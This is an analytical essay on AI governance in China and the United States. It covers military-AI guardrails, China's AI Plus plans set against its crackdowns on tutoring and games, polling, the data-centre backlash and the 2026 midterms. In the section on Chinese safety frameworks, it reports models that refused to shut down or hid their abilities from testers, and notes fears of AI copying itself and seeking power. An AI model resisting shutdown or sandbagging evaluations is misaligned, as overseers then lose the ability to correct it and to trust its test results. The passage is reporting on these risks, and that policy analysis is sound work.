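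Trump also said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by the end of November neither government had explained how it would monitor the other's compliance or what counts as a major military action. Meanwhile, Hegseth was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

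Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. He told CNBC that keeping a person in charge of military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The landmine treaty similarly singled out one practice and left the rest of military competition alone. Bessent's remark also means that the administration has already accepted, at least in words, that rivalry with China allows some kinds of restraint.

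The practice they chose is unusually hard to verify. An inspector can count mines, but a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target, and a government could remove the need for approval in wartime by changing the software. A limit on building more powerful AI might be easier to check, because training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide from satellites, though inspectors would still have to find out what its chips were doing. Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

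## AI in China's economic plans and the state's power over its industries

In July 2021 the Chinese government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. The ban destroyed most of an industry whose sales had equalled about 1 per cent of GDP. China's AI industry is now roughly the same size relative to the economy, and the government could presumably shut down much of it just as quickly. But AI is central to the government's plans, whereas officials saw tutoring as an obstacle to them.

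### What the plans expect from AI

China's cabinet, the State Council, launched its "AI Plus" initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70 per cent "penetration" for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030, when AI should be "a major growth pole". The State Council did not define penetration, so officials may be able to meet the target by counting every phone with a built-in assistant. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that AI adoption in major Chinese industries already exceeds 80 per cent, which suggests that adoption is also defined broadly.

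These targets are for using AI, and the State Council set none for building superintelligence. Ministries have since written plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others and for the "deep application" of three to five general-purpose AI models in manufacturing.

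The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Economic problems help to explain the urgency. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners admit that demand is weak, that property and local government debt remain risky, and that finding new sources of growth is a "formidable" task.

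AI has not yet become such a source. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) cites official figures of just over 1.2 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2025, or a little under 0.9 per cent of GDP. The Nation reports that officials expected the industry to grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026. Growth of 30 per cent would add 0.36 trillion yuan, or about 0.25 per cent of GDP, in an economy that has been growing by about 5 per cent a year. This overstates AI's direct contribution, because the industry figure appears to measure sales, which include the cost of parts and services bought from other industries.

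The AI industry also can't be an important source of tax yet, because its total sales are smaller than the 1.65 trillion yuan in profit and tax that the tobacco monopoly produces. The government is relying on AI's future benefits, which it hopes will come mainly from making other industries more productive. A campaign against AI would therefore threaten the government's plans much more than its current budget.

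### Local governments, state funds and state firms

The Communist Party promotes mayors and provincial governors partly on how well they carry out national priorities. The State Council ordered every region to produce "tangible results" from AI Plus, so local officials have a personal reason to attract AI companies and none to criticise them. But in July 2025 Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

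Cities also pay for AI directly. Shanghai has offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting computing power. In March 2025, investment funds owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai. If the public turned against Z.ai, these three city governments could lose money. The central government has its own AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. The agency that oversees the central government's companies has also told them to adopt AI, which makes state-owned banks, power companies and telephone networks important customers.

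The State Council also instructed officials to strengthen propaganda in order to "build a broad and cohesive social consensus" behind the initiative, so local officials who let a campaign against AI grow would be failing at part of their job.

### How the government turned on private tutoring

The Chinese Society of Education estimated that tutoring companies took in more than 800 billion yuan in 2016 and employed between 7 million and 8.5 million teachers. Investors put billions of additional dollars into online tutoring when the pandemic closed schools in 2020. The companies spent much of this money on advertising, and one warned parents that if they didn't enrol their child, it would teach the child's competitors.

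Officials and state media condemned the tutoring industry for months before they restricted it. In January 2021 the party's anti-corruption agency used its website to criticise online tutoring advertisements. Four rival companies had hired the same actress, who claimed to be a lifelong maths teacher in one advertisement and an experienced English teacher in another. In March, Xi called the disorder in tutoring a stubborn disease. By June the market regulator had fined 15 companies for offences such as false advertising and misleading prices.

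The rules came out on 24 July and covered school subjects for children in the nine years of compulsory education. Local governments had to stop licensing new tutoring companies, and existing ones had to become non-profits. The companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, accept foreign investment, or teach at weekends or in school holidays. Officials said capital had "hijacked" the industry.

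A leaked copy had reached investors the day before. In one day in New York, shares in TAL Education fell 71 per cent, Gaotu 63 per cent and New Oriental 54 per cent. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, later said the company had laid off 60,000 people that year. By late 2022 the education ministry counted 4,932 physical tutoring centres for school subjects, down from 124,000.

The government accepted these losses because tutoring made other problems worse. In May 2021 it had begun to let couples have three children, but many said they couldn't afford to educate even two. Tutoring also gave richer families an advantage in exams that were supposed to be fair. This supports Blondeel and colleagues' argument that a norm does best when it solves a problem officials already have.

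Many parents kept paying for lessons. Some hired private tutors, described them as housekeepers, and often paid more than before because classes were smaller and the tutors were breaking the rules. Enforcement later relaxed, and in August 2024 the State Council listed education and training among the services it wanted people to spend more on. New Oriental's annual revenue fell from $4.3 billion before the ban to $3 billion two years later, then returned to $4.3 billion in the year to May 2024. Part of the recovery came from teaching subjects outside the ban and from selling food and other goods in live online broadcasts.

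The government made tutoring companies disreputable among investors and drove most of them out of their main business. But there is little sign that parents became ashamed of hiring a tutor, so the government delegitimized the industry without creating a settled public stigma.

### Video games

On 3 August 2021, ten days after the tutoring rules, a newspaper run by the state news agency called online games "spiritual opium". Shares in Tencent, China's largest games company, fell more than 10 per cent during the day. The newspaper withdrew the article within hours and later republished it without the phrase.

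At the end of the month, regulators limited children under 18 to one hour of online games, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. This cost the companies little, because most of their money came from adults. At Tencent, minors' share of spending on games in China fell from 4.8 per cent in September 2020 to 1.1 per cent a year later. A freeze on approving new games, which lasted from July 2021 until April 2022, did more damage. The industry's revenue fell by about 10 per cent in 2022.

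Officials then became friendlier. In November 2022 an industry body with close links to the regulator announced that it had basically solved the problem of addiction among children. In December 2023 the regulator proposed limits on how games encourage players to spend money, and Tencent and its rival NetEase lost about $80 billion in market value. The proposal disappeared from the regulator's website a month later. By 2024 state media were praising *Black Myth: Wukong*, a Chinese game based on a classical novel, for bringing Chinese culture to foreign players.

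The limits on children remain in force, but the regulator retreated when its new rules hurt share prices. In 2021 the government had allowed tutoring companies to suffer proportionally much larger losses. By the time the regulator retreated, the property slump had worsened and officials were trying to restore investors' confidence. Dependence on growth can therefore restrain even a government that faces no elections, particularly when the economy is weak.

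### Why AI is different

| Industry | What the government gains | What officials have condemned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | About 7% of revenue | Smoking in some public places | Weak rules, growing disapproval of rude smokers |
| Tutoring | Jobs, but little revenue | Profiting from school subjects | Most companies closed, private lessons continued |
| Games | Jobs, investor confidence and cultural exports | Children's play | Strict limits for children, easier rules for companies |
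| AI | Expected growth and military power | Certain uses and unsafe behaviour | Rules on products, none against frontier development |

The crackdown on tutoring shows that the Chinese government can delegitimize a large industry in a few months without persuading a court, a parliament or the companies' owners. It doesn't show that the government would do the same to AI. Tutoring brought in little tax and had no military value, and many of the people who lost money were foreign shareholders. If officials condemned AI, they would be attacking a national plan and companies that state funds partly own.

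The State Council wants schools to use "smart learning partners and virtual teachers", which would do some of the work that tutors did. In April, the education ministry published its own "AI + Education" plan (CSET, 2026).

Tutoring also shows that official support can disappear. The authorities encouraged online lessons when schools closed in 2020, then broke up the industry a year later. A serious AI accident, or layoffs large enough to cause protests, might lead them to reconsider AI too, although its strategic value would still be a reason to keep it.

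### What China restricts now

China regulates AI products more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have needed official clearance to offer most chatbots to the public, and chatbots must not produce politically forbidden content. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that companies held back their chatbots for months that year while the internet regulator finished the rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect. The government was willing to delay an important technology until it had rules it trusted.

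Rules on human-like interaction services, which include AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft, published in December 2025, required companies to look for signs of emotional dependence, to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the human-like agents that users could design.

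Less than a year before these rules took effect, the State Council had encouraged companies to develop AI for "emotional comfort and companionship". It still wants these products, but without the user dependence that makes them profitable. Like the limits on games, the companion rules target harm to vulnerable people and leave the rest of the industry alone.

In May 2026 three government bodies told developers of AI agents to make sure they could detect and stop improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision. The government is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

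### What officials say about losing control

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and said it must stay "always under human control". He compared it to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability".

Chinese technical guidance goes into more detail. In 2024 a framework written under the internet regulator's guidance said that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may be unable to predict or control the results. It describes models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities from testers, and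 it calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk.

The same framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and proposes no limit on how capable a model may become. Its recommendations are not law. Chinese companies can also pursue superintelligence openly. In September 2025, less than a month after the State Council published AI Plus, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced that superintelligence was his company's ultimate aim.

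Officials are much less receptive when the warnings come from American companies. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, CNA reported in September 2026. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

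Both statements are consistent with Chinese policy. The government accepts that the danger exists but does not want its American competitors to decide what to do about it. It would rather work through the United Nations and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries agreed to set up in July.

### Whether Beijing would accept a limit

Some experts think China could come to support a norm against the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they describe and rank them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In 2025 Yao signed a statement calling for a ban on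 developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about catastrophic risk had spread among Chinese scientists and policy advisers, but that its effect on policy was still uncertain.

Others expect China to put growth ahead of safety. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Chinese regulators are strict about political content but lenient about much else, because they want the industry to succeed. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley say China's history of hiding and mishandling disasters is a reason to expect carelessness with AI. They wrote before China published any of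 its frameworks on loss of control over AI, but those frameworks don't show how officials would behave after an accident.

China trails the United States in AI, which also affects which limits it might accept. It should prefer an agreed maximum capability, which would let it catch up before stopping, to an immediate halt, which would preserve the American lead. But American export controls make catching up harder. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that Washington announced tougher chip restrictions in November. So Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that a proposed limit on AI is another way to keep China behind.

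Beijing is therefore most likely to accept a narrow norm that it helped to write, such as a rule against AI systems that copy themselves or escape human supervision. It could adopt such a rule without giving up any AI Plus target, since factories don't need software that copies itself. A ban on building superintelligence would also leave most of AI Plus intact, but China would have to trust the United States to stop too.

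### What outsiders can't see

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The respondents came from an online panel, which in China tends to be more urban and better educated than the population. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise something the government promotes. The question was about AI products, so the answers are weak evidence of whether respondents want anyone to build superintelligence.

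Chinese people can complain more safely about an AI companion or a fake video than about the national AI plan, just as criticising a smoker is safer than criticising the tobacco monopoly. Opposition to frontier AI could be growing without appearing in newspapers or street protests. It could also be very weak, because state media have given people few reasons to worry about Chinese models.

The government's internal debate is even harder to follow. Ministries publish their conclusions but rarely their disagreements, and nobody outside the leadership knows how Xi weighs loss of control against growth or military power. In the spring of 2021, investors with billions of dollars at stake knew new tutoring rules were coming, but most did not foresee how severe they would be.

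## Public opposition to AI in the United States and the government's response

Pollsters ask Americans about AI almost every week, whereas outsiders can only guess how many Chinese people object to it. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 they restricted data centres in almost every place that held a vote. The American government relies on AI for growth and military power, and President Trump has defended the industry, so this opposition suggests that government reliance has not protected AI from stigma.

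### Worry, disapproval and stigma

People who worry about AI expect it to cause harm, but they may still think well of the companies that build it. Disapproval means thinking badly of the technology, the companies or the government's handling of them. Neither worry nor disapproval amounts to stigma unless it also lasts and makes association with the industry damaging.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". Someone who likes AI can still answer "too fast", so the question mostly measures worry.

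In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very (38 per cent) or somewhat (35 per cent) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a "high risk" of human extinction in an October poll, only 33 per cent saw one, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

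Many Americans also disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 people in September. In it, 57 per cent said Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points from March, and 23 per cent said he had handled it well. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result from a Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters in November. Some of these people may simply dislike Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, a larger share than trusted either one.

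Opinion about AI in general has changed much less than the industry has. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72 per cent of voters already wanted to slow AI down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February 2026. The questions differ, so small differences between the results mean little. Americans were uneasy about AI before their economy relied much on it, and they don't seem to have become less so since.

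Most of them don't object to using AI. In an NBC News poll in March, reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse ratings than AI, yet 56 per cent of voters had used AI in the previous two months. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. These answers don't rule out stigma, since some smokers disapprove of smoking, but they give no sign that people are embarrassed to use a chatbot.

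The best evidence of stigma concerns politicians who support data centres. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 58 per cent of adults said they disliked politicians who supported building data centres near their homes. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Favorite CNN Star Reveals His Latest Polling Disaster* reports a CBS News poll in which 54 per cent of voters preferred a candidate who opposed new data centres in their area and 15 per cent preferred one who supported them.

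### Why data centres became unpopular so quickly

Heatmap, an energy and climate news organization, has polled repeatedly on local data centres. News Ghana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* gives Heatmap's results up to May 2026, when Heatmap polled 4,118 registered voters, and WXPR's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (2026) gives the August result. The table also includes polls by Gallup (from Mother Jones' *Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard*, 2026), Quinnipiac (from The National) and Rasmussen (from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

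| Pollster | Date | Oppose a data centre in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | September 2025 | 42% |
| Heatmap | February 2026 | 51% |
| Gallup | Spring 2026 | 70% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75% |
| UMass Amherst | September 2026 | 65% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 73% |
| Rasmussen | November 2026 | 57% |

Only Heatmap's figures show a trend, because the other pollsters used different questions and samples. UMass Amherst, for example, let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 24 per cent did. This option reduced support more than opposition. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Republicans in Quinnipiac's poll were opposed and 39 per cent in favour. In the UMass poll, 52 per cent were opposed and only 18 per cent in favour, so much of the support for data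 centres may be weak.

UMass also asked people to explain their views in their own words. The largest group, 28 per cent, mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15 per cent land use and local disruption, and 10 per cent electricity bills and other costs. Only 13 per cent mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. Jesse Rhodes, who helps direct the poll, concludes that opposition to data centres does not simply reflect a general fear of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* supports his conclusion, reporting that local opposition rose by 12 points after the spring, to 61 per cent, while broader views of AI stayed the same.

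About two-thirds of respondents in the ABC poll opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, not only near their own homes. They may still be thinking mainly of water and electricity, which are national concerns too. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (June 2026), few people claimed to know much about data centres, so some of the opposition could fade if companies built cleaner and quieter ones.

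Opposition has already been expensive for developers. Data Center Watch, which tracks projects for the industry, estimates that local campaigns had led companies to cancel at least $156 billion of construction by May, although some of it may move elsewhere. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary had approval for a data center campus beside the Great Salt Lake that would be more than twice the size of Manhattan. He called his opponents proxies for the Chinese government. After the president of the state senate asked him to shrink the project by three-quarters, he told NBC that he had no choice and agreed to roughly halve it.

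### The November elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected a rule that would have required public hearings on large industrial projects. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online election reference, had found 50 such measures for the whole of 2026, of which voters had decided 47.

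About 77 per cent of the votes on these measures favoured restrictions. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, put the total at 265,967 votes, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the turnout in recent midterms. The places that voted were also not typical, because more than half the measures began as citizens' petitions in towns where people were already organizing. But voters there had to weigh limits against investment and tax revenue, and they chose limits despite heavy spending by the industry. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

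The issue also featured in larger races. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50 per cent to 45. Brown expected the association alone to cost Husted votes, which is a sign of stigma. Democrats who campaigned partly on moratoriums won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party had not held for decades. Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns large data centres in Memphis, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. Both candidates he preferred in Texas lost.

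It is hard to say how many votes data centres changed. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But voters can call several issues major, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, and this time the country was at war and diesel was expensive.

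Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approving and building data centres. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count six winning governors who support moratoriums and at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who want a federal one. That is less than a tenth of Congress, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. The governors can do more, because states and towns control most of the permits.

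### Construction, use and frontier development

Most of the restrictions that followed the backlash apply to construction, and many are narrow. A common measure in the Midwest caps a data centre's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, and some pauses last only 180 days. But the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on those using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and their owners may benefit because they will face less new competition.

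Some states had acted before the election. Abbott paused new data centre connections to the Texas power grid during an energy audit, after years of encouraging companies to build there. New York stopped issuing permits for large data centres. In Pennsylvania, 56 per cent of voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro in July, but only 24 per cent approved of how he was handling data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a month later he announced what he called the nation's strictest guardrails for data centres.

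States have passed other laws on how people use AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. Fewer state laws cover frontier development. California makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law, but neither law limits how capable a model may become.

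A moratorium on data centres could slow frontier AI by making computing power scarcer. But a company short of computing power would probably protect its most advanced training runs and cut back elsewhere, or build in another state or country. People can vote for these measures because they want to stop superintelligence or because they want a quiet street, but the measures are much more effective at preventing local noise.

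### The companies asked for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace of frontier AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace should slow and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

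Trump rejected the idea. He called fears about AI a "hoax", said the technology would be "more good than bad by a lot" and described people who opposed local data centres as "stupid". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and hosted technology executives at the White House to sign a voluntary accord. The accord encourages companies to monitor models during training, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent committee to oversee their controls. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

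The accord is weaker than most Americans want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed regulations, but *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported in October that none was likely to advance soon. In mid-November Trump still favoured voluntary safeguards, though he said a few days later that he could accept "reasonable" regulation.

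In October Anthropic announced it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a "public benefit fund", if shareholders approved, and add more as the company's value grew. Musk promised a SpaceX share to "every kid in America". Both seem to be responses to the backlash, and neither would slow AI development.

Unlike AI companies, which have warned about their own technology, tobacco and oil companies publicly disputed the harm their products caused. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company spent years publicly casting doubt on it. Campaigners had to prove the harm first, but when internal documents showed what the companies had known, the deceit further damaged their reputations. Opponents of AI can quote AI companies'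 warnings, but they will find it harder to accuse those companies of a cover-up.

### Whether the companies mean it

There are good reasons to suspect that AI executives' warnings and calls for regulation are self-interested. Executives who warn that their product could overpower humanity are also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. Regulation can hurt small competitors more than large ones, and executives who help to write the rules can steer them away from their own products. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI had asked for regulation only for models above a certain threshold, which excluded everything it was then selling. Vox reported that the company was also lobbying to weaken European rules. Altman argued at the time that people in democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI".

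Tobacco offers a precedent for this too. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes in the United States. Its rivals opposed the law and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because they expected its limits on advertising to protect the leading brand.

But some of the evidence doesn't fit a purely cynical reading. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at a cost it estimates in the billions. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its newest model over safety concerns. The cancellation was expensive, although releasing a model that then broke into someone's computers might have cost more. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing,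 but Pointer doesn't say that safety was the reason.

Executives who call for a slowdown could both fear AI and want to protect their companies' lead. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, it keeps its position and saves money. Either motive would therefore lead an executive to ask for a coordinated slowdown. The executives' fear seems mostly sincere, but their proposals leave a great deal under their own companies' control. The most useful test would be whether they support binding limits that also apply to their own companies.

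In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may believe a warning from someone they distrust if it seems to go against that person's interests, but they are less likely to believe the same person's assurance that the company can manage the danger.

### How much dependence explains

The gap between public opinion and federal policy is the best evidence that dependence matters. Most Americans want binding rules, but the administration has offered voluntary ones, citing competition with China and the industry's value. Officials would have more reason to ignore so many voters before an election if they believed that restrictions would endanger something they needed more than those voters' support.

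Other explanations are plausible. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, before his officials began claiming that the economy depended on AI. He dislikes regulation in general, his family has invested in AI, and Musk is his party's largest donor. No internal papers have yet shown economic officials blocking a safety rule, whereas Cabinet papers showed New Zealand's ministers weighing tobacco revenue.

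Events in the states are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the barrier theory. Texas has more than 400 data centres and about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. Its Republican governor paused new connections, and voters then replaced him with a Democrat who promised to stop construction. Ohio, another of the largest markets, passed about half of November's local measures. In both states, people living near the industry had more to gain from it than most Americans, but they also faced noise and higher electricity bills.

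The government's arguments may still have influenced what people ask for. The AP-NORC poll found that 76 per cent of Democrats but only 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop development completely. When Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping temporarily, until experts can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, 30 per cent chose it and 47 per cent preferred to slow down.

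The argument about China is less persuasive when people weigh it against local costs. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), a June survey of 2,585 registered voters, found that 54 per cent said data centres were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29 per cent said they were important for national security and competing with China. Even Trump's strongest supporters opposed a data centre in their own community by 42 to 25 per cent in the UMass poll. When Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, she will have to decide whether to halt construction in a state that has benefited from the boom more than almost any other.
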